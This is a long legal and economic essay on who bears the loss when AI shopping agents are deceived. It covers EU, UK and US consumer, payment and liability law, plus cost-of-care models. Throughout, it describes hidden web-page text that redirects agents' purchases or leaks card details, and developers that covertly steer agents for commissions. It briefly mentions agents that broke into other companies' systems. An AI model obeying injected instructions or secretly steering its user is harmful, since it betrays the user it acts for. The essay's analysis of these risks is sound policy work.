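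EU legislators could adopt it by adding a version of Article 23(a) to the Digital Fairness Act. According to Legal 500, breaking any rule in the proposal's chapter on digital fairness would be an unfair practice in its own right. An authority would then not have to prove that the hidden line distorted a consumer's decision, which is where the current proposal is weakest. There is still time to make the change, and Sibony and colleagues list AI agents among the subjects that deserve closer study before the act becomes law.

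### Unstable, cheap and short-lived agents

Busch doubts that agents have a stable character. Whether an agent takes risks or avoids them depends heavily on the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and on what the user types. If a court asked how the ordinary agent behaves, one sentence in a prompt could change the answer. People's behavior also varies, though less, because they shop differently when they are tired or in a hurry. The FTC deals with this by judging consumers "in the circumstances". A court could likewise test an agent with the developer's default instructions.

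The user's request is harder to standardise. A regulator deciding whether to ban a page should test it with a range of typical requests, because many people will visit it. In a claim by one buyer, the court should use what that buyer actually typed. Someone who told an agent to pick whatever had the largest discount made the agent easier to fool, and a court might reasonably hold that against them. A reasonable-agent standard therefore gives the parties more to argue about than the human benchmark does, though this doesn't make it unworkable.

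Tying the standard to the best models would leave people with cheap agents unprotected. Making them bear the consequences of choosing a cheap agent would be fairer if shoppers could tell a good agent from a bad one, but *Consumer Agents* (2026) warns that they may trust agents too much or be unable to assess their performance. It would be better to define the ordinary agent by use instead of ability, though this still leaves a choice about how to count use.

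Suppose that a hidden line misleads the agent used for 60 percent of purchases in 2 percent of runs, the agent used for 30 percent in 20 percent of runs, and a cheap agent used for the other 10 percent in 90 percent of runs. The overall rate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 90, or 16.2 percent. If "ordinary" means the most popular agent, the seller wins easily. If it means the average across all purchases, the line misleads the agent in about one purchase in six, which a court might well consider a significant minority. The average seems fairer, because more than half of the misdirected purchases are made through the cheap agent, and the popularity test leaves them out.

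Sellers can object that they do not know which agent is visiting. This does little to help the maker of the leaky boot, who knows that the claim is false whoever reads it. It also does not help a marketplace that builds its own shopping agent, because the marketplace knows exactly which agent is reading its pages. Busch thinks regulators should treat this arrangement, among others, separately.

For an honest independent shop, the objection is serious under the weakest-agent standard. Identification technology would help only a little. Tech Policy Press describes how the EU's new digital identity rules (eIDAS 2) could let a website check that an agent is authorized to act for someone. The shop would then know whose agent had arrived, but not how well it reads. Bartholomew and Becher, in The Regulatory Review, propose audited "nutrition labels" showing which sources an agent consults and how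 it weighs its recommendations. They want these labels mainly for consumers and the public, but a shop could use them too.

Agents can also conceal things about the user. Malloch and Rust imagine people using them to shop anonymously, which would keep a seller from learning that a customer is elderly or recently bereaved and exploiting it. But the EU's rule on vulnerable groups applies only if the seller could have foreseen the effect on such a group, so anonymity could also make the rule harder to invoke.

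Models also change faster than courts decide cases. A judge in 2029 might have to decide what an ordinary agent would have done in 2026, several generations of models earlier. Courts already do something similar when they judge a doctor by the medical knowledge available at the time of treatment. But the rulings would be less useful as precedent. Sellers would learn little about 2029 from a ruling that a hidden line misled ordinary agents in 2026, while a ruling that "waterproof" is false for a boot that leaks would still be useful to them.

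This is a good reason to prefer rules that depend less on the current state of software, but not a reason to wait. Busch thinks acting too late is now the greater danger, since market structures are not yet fixed. He suggests that the Commission first update its guidance on existing consumer law and leave detailed technical rules until it is clearer which communication standards agents will use.

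### Panels of agents as evidence

Critics of reasonableness standards have long complained that the reasonable person tends to resemble the judge. Judges can draw on their own experience of shopping, and the ECJ expects them to decide most cases about the average consumer without a survey. But they have no experience of processing a web page as a language model does, so they would need results from testing agents to apply any standard that depends on how agents behave.

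A consumer survey cannot fill the gap, because it measures what people take an advertisement to mean, and an agent's user may never have seen the advertisement. Ceren Canal Aruoba told Bloomberg Law that shopping agents may eventually shift the reasonable consumer standard because they blur the chain of persuasion. A court could examine that chain in two steps, using a panel of agents to test how the seller's page affects the agent and a survey to find out what users understand by the agent's recommendation. If most users think that "best match" means the agent compared the boots on quality, that is good evidence that the hidden line misled them.

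For the panel, an expert would choose agents in proportion to their use at the time of the purchase and run each one many times on a saved copy of the shop. Only half of the runs would include the disputed text, with everything else the same. The expert would also shuffle the order of the products, because agents favour some positions over others.

Suppose the panel makes 200 purchases with the hidden line and 200 without it, and chooses the seller's boot 60 times (30 percent) with the line and 20 times (10 percent) without it. The difference is 20 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/200 + 0.1 × 0.9/200), or about 3.9 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 12 to 28 points. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so a regulator would have convincing evidence that the line works.

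A single user who wants compensation must prove that the line caused their own purchase, since the agent might have chosen the same boot anyway. Of the 60 purchases with the line, about 20 would have happened without it, so the line caused about 40. The chance that it caused this user's purchase is therefore about two in three, which meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not. If the line had raised the rate from 10 to 15 percent, it would have caused only one purchase in three. With enough runs, a regulator could still prove that the line worked, but each user would probably lose. Unless a log of the agent's reasoning provides more evidence, an individual buyer can prove causation only if the trick more than doubles the boot's sales.

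The standards require different amounts of this evidence. The weakest-agent standard would require only one susceptible agent and proof that the seller could have foreseen its visits. The expert-buyer standard hardly needs a panel, because the court asks what information was available, not what agents did with it. Under the defeated-instructions rule, the most useful evidence is the user's original request, a record of what the agent read, and reruns without the falsehood.

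Panels have practical weaknesses. Developers retire old models, so a court may need them to keep past versions or give experts access. Each side could also hire an expert who picks agents and requests that favour its case. A court could reduce that risk by appointing its own expert, or by making both sides agree on the panel before anyone runs it. A dishonest shop might recognise the testers and show them a clean page, so the saved copy has to come from a real agent's visit.

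Even a perfect panel would show only how often agents make a mistake, not whether the law should excuse it. If every agent on the market obeyed hidden instructions, obeying them would be ordinary behaviour, but a seller could still argue that all the developers had been careless. Courts make the same kind of judgment about human shoppers, although shoppers, unlike agents, can't be redesigned. Courts excuse shoppers for skipping the small print but not for believing that Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

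### Purchases that the user confirms

Busch suggests that consumer law might distinguish between agents that ask for approval before buying and agents that buy on their own. If a person reviews each purchase, disclosure at that moment may be enough. If nobody does, he would compensate with stricter requirements for the agent's design, and perhaps with "circuit breakers" that require the person's confirmation above a certain price or for certain kinds of product. He is discussing consumer law in general, but the same distinction could apply to the benchmark for deception.

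When the user confirms the purchase, a court can examine a human decision and apply the human benchmark to what the user saw. If the agent wrote "waterproof" and left out the twenty-hour limit, an ordinary user would have misunderstood how waterproof the boot was. If the agent reported the limit and the user clicked "buy" anyway, the user should not get compensation for it under any of the six standards. If the agent never mentioned the countdown, it can have misled the user only by changing which boot the agent proposed.

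When an agent makes a purchase autonomously, the court has only the page, the user's instructions and the record of what the agent did. The functional test and the defeated-instructions rule suit that evidence better because neither requires that a human believed something at the moment of sale.

A user's confirmation click should not excuse a seller for anything the user could not have learned from the agent's summary. Otherwise, a seller who corrupted the agent would benefit from a confirmation that the corruption helped to obtain. Confirmation should not affect whether a regulator bans a page, because the same page serves buyers who confirm and buyers who do not, and the seller may not know who will confirm. It is relevant in individual claims, where the court has to decide what caused one person's loss.

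Courts would then need to know which setting the user had chosen. Dolejš explains that the Digital Fairness Act proposal would require the company offering the agent to confirm the user's choice on a "durable medium", which in EU law includes an email. The date of that record would matter because users could change the setting at any time, so a $149 boot might need approval one day but not the next.

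An existing EU law, the Consumer Rights Directive, complicates the distinction. It requires online buyers to acknowledge explicitly that they must pay, typically by clicking a suitably labelled button, and a consumer is not bound by the order if the trader fails to ensure this. Busch says it is unclear whether an agent can give that acknowledgement for its user. If it cannot, someone whose agent bought the leaking boots on its own could escape the contract without proving deception, while someone who clicked the button would have to prove it. The Commission presumably does not want that result, since its proposal would let users give up confirmation altogether.

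## Who bears the loss when an agent is misled: seller, user, developer or payment provider

Suppose an agent buying on its own pays $149 for hiking boots that the seller's page calls waterproof, and the boots leak on the user's first walk. Under the law, the seller should fairly clearly bear this loss. It is much less clear who should bear the loss if the seller has disappeared, or if the boots are sound but the seller used hidden text to get the agent to buy them.

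### The seller

The user's simplest claim is for breach of express warranty, which does not depend on deception. In most US states, a seller's factual statement about goods, such as "waterproof", becomes an express warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain. A buyer who acts promptly can usually return the boots and recover the price, or keep them and claim the difference in value. If the boots would be worth $149 waterproof but are worth $60 for dry weather, the buyer can claim $89. A court does not need a standard for reasonable consumers or reasonable agents to decide whether the boots keep water out.

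EU law requires sellers to repair or replace goods that do not match their description, and to reduce the price or refund it if that fails. UK buyers can reject faulty goods for a full refund within 30 days. In both places, most online buyers can also cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. Of these remedies, only cancellation clearly helps a user whose agent followed a hidden instruction and bought a product that was neither faulty nor misdescribed. US federal law gives buyers no general right to cancel online purchases.

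A deception claim can recover more than the buyer lost. Under section 349 of New York's General Business Law, *Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful* (2026), an injured buyer can recover actual damages or $50, whichever is greater. If the seller broke the law knowingly or wilfully, the court may award up to three times the actual damages, capped at $1,000. The buyer who lost $89 could therefore receive up to $267, and perhaps lawyers' fees.

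Regulators' powers vary more. A business that breaks UK consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate buyers, according to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). In the US, the FTC can order a business to stop, but usually cannot fine it unless it broke a specific rule or an earlier order. The FTC has a rule on fake reviews, so it could fine the seller with 400 paid reviews, but it may not be able to fine the seller of the leaky boot. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it harder for the FTC to win refunds for buyers in court.

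A seller might blame the agent if, for example, it opened a test report showing that the boot leaks, overlooked the finding and bought the boot anyway. This argument does little to help a seller who lied on purpose. In *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a victim's carelessness does not reduce damages for deceit, and many US states treat intentional fraud the same way. The argument is more likely to help a seller who carelessly repeated a supplier's claim, because US courts often reduce or refuse damages for negligent misrepresentation when the buyer was careless too. Either seller would first have to persuade the court that the agent's carelessness counts as the user's. A regulator can ignore the argument, since it judges the seller's page by its likely effect on buyers in general.

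### The user

The agent's purchase normally binds its user, so the user bears the $149 loss until one of those claims succeeds. American courts let a buyer undo a contract if a material misrepresentation induced it and the buyer was justified in relying on it, even if the seller made the false statement innocently. Imputing the agent's knowledge to the user could weaken that claim if the agent had read something that contradicted the listing.

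The European Law Institute's model rules would give users another way to avoid the loss. They distinguish the user's contract with the supplier of the digital assistant (the developer, in the boot example) from the user's contract with the seller. Article 22 limits how far the assistant's actions count as the consumer's when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations, according to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025).

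Article 22 probably would not release the user who received the leaky boots, because the agent did what anyone would expect when it bought boots described as waterproof for a user who had asked for waterproof boots. It might well release a user whose agent obeyed a stranger's hidden order. It could also release a user whose agent malfunctioned on an honest seller's page. Sophia Tang, a law professor who commented on the rules at the webinar, worried about fairness to traders in such cases. The rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, which might let the honest seller recover from the developer.

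Even specialist lawyers find it hard to decide which purchases are unexpected. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft prepared with UNCITRAL, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The definitions cover actions outside the limits set in the contract, actions that the parties could not reasonably have expected, and actions that deviate from the objectives the user gave the system.

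The terms are for contracts between businesses, but the boot example shows how much the choice of definition matters. Only the third definition might cover the leaky pair, because the user's objective was to get waterproof boots. Even then, the seller could reply that the agent followed the objective perfectly and the boots failed to meet it. According to the draft, a broad reading of "unexpected" would include interference by third parties, while the narrowest would cover only surprises that come from a system's capacity to learn. A hidden instruction would probably count under the broad reading but not the narrowest.

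### What the developer's contract says

A user who blames the agent will first have to deal with the developer's terms of service. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by a US trade body for retail banks, reports on a symposium of banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. Participants doubted that these contracts could protect users much, since users have little bargaining power and rarely read them. Providers of most online tools also use arbitration clauses that restrict class actions, and few people will arbitrate alone over $149.

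Disclaimers have limits, however. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis is summarised in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), contracts between a business and its AI vendor do not bind consumers or regulators. If one company offers the agent and another makes the model, their contract can settle who reimburses whom, but it cannot stop the user from suing either. UK law also prevents a company from excluding its duty to provide a service to consumers with reasonable care and skill.

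*To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, a bill that Senator Dick Durbin introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, contains provisions on developers' liability for harm to consumers and on "unconscionable" limits to liability. It went to the Judiciary Committee.

If no contract term helps, the user could argue that the developer was negligent. That would be hard to show if the agent simply believed the word "waterproof", since a sensible person would have believed it too. It would be easier if the agent obeyed a hidden instruction. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, some models ignored injected instructions that made others send every payment to the dishonest business. A user could offer such results as evidence that a safer design was available. Frankfurt Kurnit also warns that conduct now considered reasonable may look negligent once industry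 standards are established.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from blaming the system for the harm, PYMNTS reports. The user still has to prove fault, and negligence law in most US states gives little help with purely financial losses. Courts generally leave those losses to contract, so the user has to rely on the terms of service.

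### Product liability and the missing $149

Product liability seems to avoid the problem of fault. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect whether or not it was careless, and it cannot exclude that liability by contract. The directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

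But the Directive does not cover purely financial loss. Article 6 limits compensation to death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the defective product itself, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The recitals list pure economic loss among the harms that do not by themselves trigger liability. A user who has only lost $149 therefore has no claim against the developer under the Directive, however defective the agent was. The user may still have a remedy under national contract law.

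If the boots leaked on a winter mountain and the user lost a toe to frostbite, the Directive could apply, most obviously to the bootmaker. To also recover from the developer, the user would have to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the injury. That seems hard to show if the agent relied on the same false label as everyone else, but it might be easier if the agent had promised to check safety reports and didn't.

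US product liability law similarly distinguishes physical harm from a buyer's disappointment with a product. The symposium's participants thought users could in principle bring product liability claims over harmful agents, but doubted that many would do so over small sums.

### The care of a prudent person

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would give agents duties to their users that no contract could remove. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first, although Warner could reintroduce it.

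Senator Mark Warner's office published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* in June (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The draft would bar an agent from managing a user's shopping in a way that benefits the agent at the user's expense, causes reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would also require the agent to act with the care, skill and diligence of "an ordinarily prudent person". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes similar duties in the bill Warner later introduced.

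The last duty applies a human benchmark to the agent instead of the seller. A prudent human assistant would probably have bought the leaky boots, because the page said they were waterproof. But no prudent assistant would obey an order hidden in a shop's web page to prefer that shop's boots. The duty is therefore most useful to the user in the hidden-text case, where applying a human benchmark to the seller gives the user the least help.

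The draft bill would leave many bad purchases uncovered. It concerns agents that deal with platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers a month, so it would probably not cover a purchase from a small bootmaker's own website. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not address agents that control the user's browser and deal with a platform as if they were the user. The draft requires the company behind the agent to take "reasonable measures" to ensure compliance, and a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agent counts against the company, but a single purchase of boots would not establish a pattern.

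The FTC would enforce the duties, and the draft would require it to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, but fines do not refund the user. Davis Wright Tremaine note that the bill does not divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation. They also list manipulation by prompt injection among the questions it leaves open. The draft would at least make evidence easier to get, because agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions and show them to the user on request. But an entry such as "bought boots, $149" would not prove much unless the record also included what the agent had read.

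Article 15 of the European Law Institute's rules would require suppliers to warn users once they know that a trading partner is problematic. This would not help the first person whose agent buys the leaky boots, but it might help later buyers. Developers are better placed than users to notice a pattern of deception because they may see complaints about hundreds of bad purchases, while a user sees only one. Participants at the webinar discussed whether this sort of advantage makes suppliers best placed to avoid the risk, and also discussed insurance. Tang thought that some of the liability provisions might burden suppliers too heavily. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission likewise cautioned that some of the rules may go too far and discourage innovation.

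### When the developer misleads its own user

A developer can also deceive its user when no seller has misled the agent. It might take a secret commission from a bootmaker and present that company's boots as "the best match". Regulators have said more about this kind of conduct than about agents misled by sellers.

In July 2026, the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warned AI companies against steering a system's output contrary to consumers' reasonable expectations. The FTC (2026) presented the proposal as a response to "undisclosed ideological objectives" and to state laws such as Colorado's AI statute, not as a shopping rule. But its reasoning covers more than politics. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, interprets the theory as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives".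 A shopping agent that secretly seeks a commission from a bootmaker has such an objective.

According to Inside Privacy, the FTC says that inaccuracies from technological limitations, including hallucinations, generally do not raise the same concerns as intentional steering. An agent that relied on a false "waterproof" claim would presumably be treated as mistaken, not as intentionally steering the user. Under the proposal, a company could also avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently enough to change what users expect, but a disclosure in the terms of service would not be enough.

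Civil liberties groups objected to the proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue that it would violate the First Amendment by letting a federal agency decide which AI answers are accurate. They say developers have no neutral version of a language model to return to, because training one requires choosing how it will behave. They compare the policy to ordering newspapers to either change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer that an agency finds sufficient. They also argue that the FTC lacks the power to override state AI laws in this way. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), joined by eight other organisations, asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. Free Press (2026) pointed out that the FTC would still have to show a material misrepresentation or omission in each case.

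These objections are strongest for political and social questions. Whether a developer disclosed a commission on boots is a question of commercial fact. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories accept that the FTC may pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial injury. The agency would hardly need the new statement to pursue a hidden commission, because concealing a paid recommendation is ordinary deception.

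Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, addressed responsibility for agents more directly at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, in the context of a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. He compared agents to tools and saw no mystery about who is responsible "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it". Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, reads the remarks as the administration's clearest message yet that companies answer for their autonomous agents. The comparison is less helpful in shopping, because the user is the one who tells the tool to buy boots.

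Ferguson's earlier position also suggests caution about holding developers liable when sellers fool their agents. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, partly because the tool's users would have done any deceiving. The agency later cancelled that order. A developer could similarly argue that the seller who planted the hidden text did the deceiving. The comparison is imperfect because Rytr's customers might have been the deceivers, while the developer's customer is the victim.

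A developer faces more legal risk if it made strong marketing claims about its agent. Nair (2026), in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, counted at least 13 FTC actions between September 2024 and August 2026, all about marketing claims for AI. If a company advertises that its agent "spots fake deals" and the agent regularly buys them, the advertisement may deceive users even if the company never intended the agent to fail. This is probably the easiest way to apply current US deception law to a developer whose agent was fooled.

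New York's section 349 has also banned unfair and abusive practices since 17 February 2026. A practice can be abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a person's reasonable reliance on someone "to act in the relying person's interests". People who ask an agent for the best boots rely on it in much this way, so a developer's hidden commission fits the wording well. The wording applies poorly when a seller fools the agent, because the developer took no advantage of anyone.

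The seller's conduct could instead fall under another part of the New York definition, which covers taking unreasonable advantage of a person's inability to protect their interests in selecting a product. A user cannot guard against a line that only software reads, and the seller wrote it to exploit that. This provision may fit the hidden text better than any claim about a false statement. However, only the state's attorney general can sue over abusive or unfair practices, while injured buyers can sue only over deceptive ones.

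UK law is the most likely of these to hold the company offering an agent responsible for a seller's lie. The CMA's March 2026 guidance says that a business is as responsible for its AI agent's actions as it would be for an employee's, even if someone else designed or provided the agent. Cooley (2026) concludes that responsibility falls on the business deploying the agent, not on the maker of the underlying model. In one of the guidance's examples, a service's agent finds and recommends the cheapest matching deals. Its results should be accurate and match the customer's request, and the business should disclose links with suppliers. RPC notes that the guidance is not legally binding, although the statutes it is based on are.

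If such an agent wrongly tells its user "these boots are waterproof", the company offering it has made a false statement of its own, and a misleading statement can break UK consumer law even if the trader honestly believed it. The case against the company would be harder if the agent bought the boots without saying anything about them. The CMA's guidance tells businesses to test and monitor their agents and to fix repeated errors quickly, which suggests what the CMA would look for in practice.

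| Rule | A seller fooled the agent | The developer secretly steers its user | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC's proposed statement | Generally not covered | Covered, though the FTC's focus is ideology | FTC |
| Existing US ban on deception | Covered if the developer oversold the agent | Covered | FTC |
| New York's ban on abusive reliance | Probably not covered | Covered | State attorney general |
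| UK consumer law, as the CMA explains it | Possibly covered if the agent repeats the lie | Covered | CMA and other enforcers |
| AI AGENT Act, discussion draft | Covered if a prudent person would have avoided the mistake | Covered | FTC, if the bill passes |

### Banks, cards and "unauthorised" purchases

The Consumer Bankers Association expects that users who cannot get an answer from the seller will often call their bank. It says the rules that made people comfortable with electronic payments may not protect them when an agent pays.

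In the US, Regulation E caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers at $50 if the consumer reports them within two days of discovery, and at $500 if the report comes within 60 days. After that there may be no cap. The bank must prove that a transfer was authorised. But a consumer who gives a card or login to another person may have to pay for what that person does with it, even if they exceed the consumer's instructions. For credit cards, Regulation Z caps liability at $50, but the cap does not apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority.

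The association calls it unclear, at best, whether these exceptions cover AI agents. Its members have a stake in the answer because they refund customers when a payment counts as unauthorised. A user could argue that Regulation E's exception doesn't apply because it refers to giving access to another *person*, and an AI agent is not one. A bank could reply that the user gave access to the developer, which is a company and therefore a legal person.

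None of this matters much for the leaky boots. The user let the agent spend up to $150 on boots, and the agent paid the seller it meant to pay, in the right amount. A lie about the boots makes the purchase a bad bargain, but does not make the payment unauthorised. The payment is probably also authorised when hidden text leads the agent to buy sound boots. The user has a better argument that it was unauthorised if hidden text leads the agent to buy a gift card for a stranger. If the text instead leads the agent to reveal the card number, and a thief then uses it, the payment looks like ordinary card fraud.

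The result is similar under EU payment law, where liability depends on whether the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. Banks must normally refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day. If someone used a lost or stolen payment instrument, the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if the customer was grossly negligent. When an agent pays within limits its user approved, the user has probably consented, even if a seller lied to the agent. A bank might consider it grossly negligent to give an agent one's banking password, though giving it a purpose-built payment token would be different.

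Users are more likely to succeed if they dispute the goods rather than the payment. US credit card users can sometimes raise a complaint about the seller with the card issuer if they have already tried to resolve it and still owe the money. The purchase must exceed $50 and generally have taken place in the user's state or within 100 miles of home, and state law decides where an online purchase took place. In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the card issuer jointly liable for a seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract when the item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000.

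Card networks also have chargeback rules, which generally let buyers dispute goods that do not match the description. The user's bank recovers the money from the seller's bank, which recovers it from the seller. If the seller has vanished, the seller's bank usually bears the loss. Chargebacks are therefore the most practical remedy for the leaky boots, because the user does not need to hire a lawyer or show what the agent believed.

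Agents could strain the chargeback system. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that its designers expected a manageable number of purchases, made by people, and that one agent's error could lead many users to file disputes at once. It also notes that an agent may choose a newer payment method, such as a stablecoin (a digital token tied to a currency), because it costs less. The user could then lose the right to a chargeback.

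Voluntary schemes may fill part of the gap. On 14 April 2026, American Express announced a plan to protect cardholders from their agents' mistakes. Under the terms in *The next generation of commerce* (American Express, 2026), the protection covers eligible US cards and purchases through agents registered with the company. It applies only if the agent sent American Express the purchase intent that the cardholder approved and the purchase deviated from it. The cardholder must first start a return where possible. American Express says the protection is coming in the future and reserves the right to change the terms.

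The plan separates an agent's error from a seller's. Gebb, an American Express executive, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that consumers can already dispute merchants' errors, and that the new problem arises when the agent has made a mistake but neither the merchant nor the cardholder has. The four purchases below show how the distinction might work for a user who asked for the best waterproof boots under $150.

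| What the agent did | Unauthorised payment? | Dispute with the seller over the goods? | American Express's planned protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought boots falsely described as waterproof | No | Yes | Doubtful, because the seller made the error |
| Bought sound boots after reading hidden text | Probably not | Probably not | Doubtful, because "best" is subjective |
| Bought honest boots for $190 | Unclear | No | Probably |
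| Bought a gift card for a stranger after reading hidden text | Arguable | Unclear | Probably, if the agent sent the original request |

American Express gives "best" as an example of an intent too subjective to verify, and may refuse claims based on it. A user who asked for waterproof boots with a named rating, a weight under two pounds and free returns would have a much stronger claim if the agent bought something else. If the boots met all those terms and a hidden line of text only led the agent to choose them over an equally good pair, the user would have no loss to recover.

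## Economic models: how each standard changes what developers and sellers build

Who pays for a deceived agent's purchase also affects how many such purchases happen, because people try harder to prevent losses they would have to bear. Economists have studied this mostly for accidents, where the person who causes the harm and the person who suffers it could often both have been more careful. Sales to shopping agents are similar, since sellers can tell the truth, developers can build skeptical agents, and users can set limits or confirm each purchase.

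### Care on both sides

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a barge that sank in New York harbour. Two men working from a tug had adjusted the barge's mooring lines badly, and it broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak in time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner must take a precaution if the burden of taking it, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. He held that the barge's owner should have had someone on board during working hours, and let the company recover only two thirds of the damage from the sinking. Hand was judging the party that suffered the loss, and a user whose agent believed a false listing is in the same position.

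In Shavell's (2005) model in *Liability for Accidents*, the injurer spends x on care, the victim spends y, and the probability of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either spends more. If an accident causes harm h, the goal is to minimise x + y + p(x, y)h, the total cost of precautions and accidents. When the injurer always pays in full, the victim has no financial reason to be careful. A defence of contributory negligence, under which careless victims get nothing, gives the victim one. Both sides then choose the levels of care that minimise the total cost, provided that courts know what those levels are and each side controls its own care.

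The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a simpler rule, which puts the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Shavell notes that this assumes either party could have prevented the accident alone. Calabresi and Hirschoff later compared the idea with Hand's formula and preferred their own version. Under it, a court would ask which party was in the best position to weigh a precaution's costs and benefits and act on the result, rather than weigh them itself.

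For the leaky boot, that party is the seller, who can drop the word "waterproof" and lose only the profit from the false claim. If the seller is out of reach, the developer is usually better placed than the user to prevent the deception, because one change to an agent protects everyone who uses it and most users do not know how it reads a page.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes 1,000,000 purchases a year, that 1 percent of them involve deception, and that each of those 10,000 purchases costs the user $40, for a total loss of $400,000. A skeptical design would prevent 80 percent of those losses, or $320,000. Each year it would cost the developer $150,000 in engineering and computing, and it would cost users $50,000 in lost value when the agent wrongly refuses good purchases. The design passes Hand's test because its total cost of $200,000 is less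 than the $320,000 in losses it prevents.

Users could confirm every purchase instead. At 30 seconds each, a million confirmations would take more than 8,300 hours, worth about $125,000 at $15 an hour. Confirmation would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least 31 percent of the losses, which seems unlikely when users see little more than the agent's summary.

Suppose first that the law requires sellers to compensate every deceived user and is always enforced. Sellers then stop deceiving agents if a deceptive sale earns them less than the $40 they would have to pay. Developers don't invest in skeptical design because it isn't needed. This result holds only if courts can find the sellers, and the sellers can pay and know which of their claims are misleading.

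Now suppose that only one case in ten leads to payment. A seller expects to pay $4 for each deceptive sale, so deception is profitable whenever it earns more than that. If sellers carry on as before, users recover $40,000 and bear the remaining $360,000. Skeptical design would save them 80 percent of this, or $288,000, so they would pay $200,000 for it if they could tell which agents had it. The developer loses nothing when a user's boots leak, so it will build the design only if users reward it.

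Enforcement this weak is plausible. In Shavell's model, a victim sues only if the harm exceeds the cost of suing, and few lawsuits cost less than $40. Some sellers also have little to lose by disappearing. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a study of markets in which AI agents trade, describes how a trader with an easily replaced identity can cheat, abandon that identity, and return under a new one. Higher penalties would help against sellers who stay. If a seller had to pay $400 in one case out of ten, the expected payment would again be $40 per case. With triple damages, as in New York, it would be only $12.

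If an expert would have caught all of these tricks, users bear the full $400,000 under an expert-buyer standard. This gives them the most to gain from skeptical design, but again they will pay for it only if they can recognise it. Because sellers pay nothing, the assumption that the rate of deception would stay at 1 percent is optimistic. If the rate doubled, skeptical design would leave $160,000 of losses instead of $80,000.

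In the final case, sellers are liable, with one case in ten enforced, and the developer also owes its users a duty of care. The seller cannot use the developer's carelessness as a defence. A developer that omits the skeptical design must pay for the losses the design would have prevented, minus what users recovered from sellers. That comes to $288,000, more than the $150,000 the design costs the developer, so the developer builds it. This result assumes that someone enforces the duty. If the developer expected to pay less than about 52 percent of the $288,000, ignoring the duty would be cheaper.

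| Rule | What sellers do | Yearly losses if users can judge agents | Yearly losses if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller liability, always enforced | Tell the truth | About $0 | About $0 |
| Seller liability, one case in ten enforced | Deceive if it earns more than $4 | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| Expert-buyer standard | Deceive if it earns anything | $80,000 or more | $400,000 or more |
| Weak seller liability plus a developer's duty | Deceive if it earns more than $4 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

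The table shows losses before any compensation. When users can judge agents, the developer's duty adds little, because they would have paid for a skeptical agent anyway. The duty is the only one of the last three rules that leads developers to build one when users cannot judge agents.

All four results include the user's $40 as a loss to society, although some of it may be the seller's gain. Consumer law does not treat a cheated buyer's loss as cancelled by the seller's profit. An economist interested only in total wealth might object to spending $200,000 to prevent a transfer of money, but that objection omits the honest sales lost because buyers fear being cheated.

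### Whether protection makes developers careless

*Economic models of consumer protection* (Armstrong, 2011) compares over-protected consumers to drivers with full insurance, who may take less care. *Consumer protection and the incentive to become informed* (Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou, 2008) models a cap on prices that gives shoppers less reason to search. With fewer people searching, the prices shoppers pay may rise for everyone. Skeptical agents could have the same effect as those searchers, since a seller who expects some agents to check has a reason to be honest with all of them. If protecting credulous agents led fewer developers to build skeptical ones, users of every agent might be worse off.

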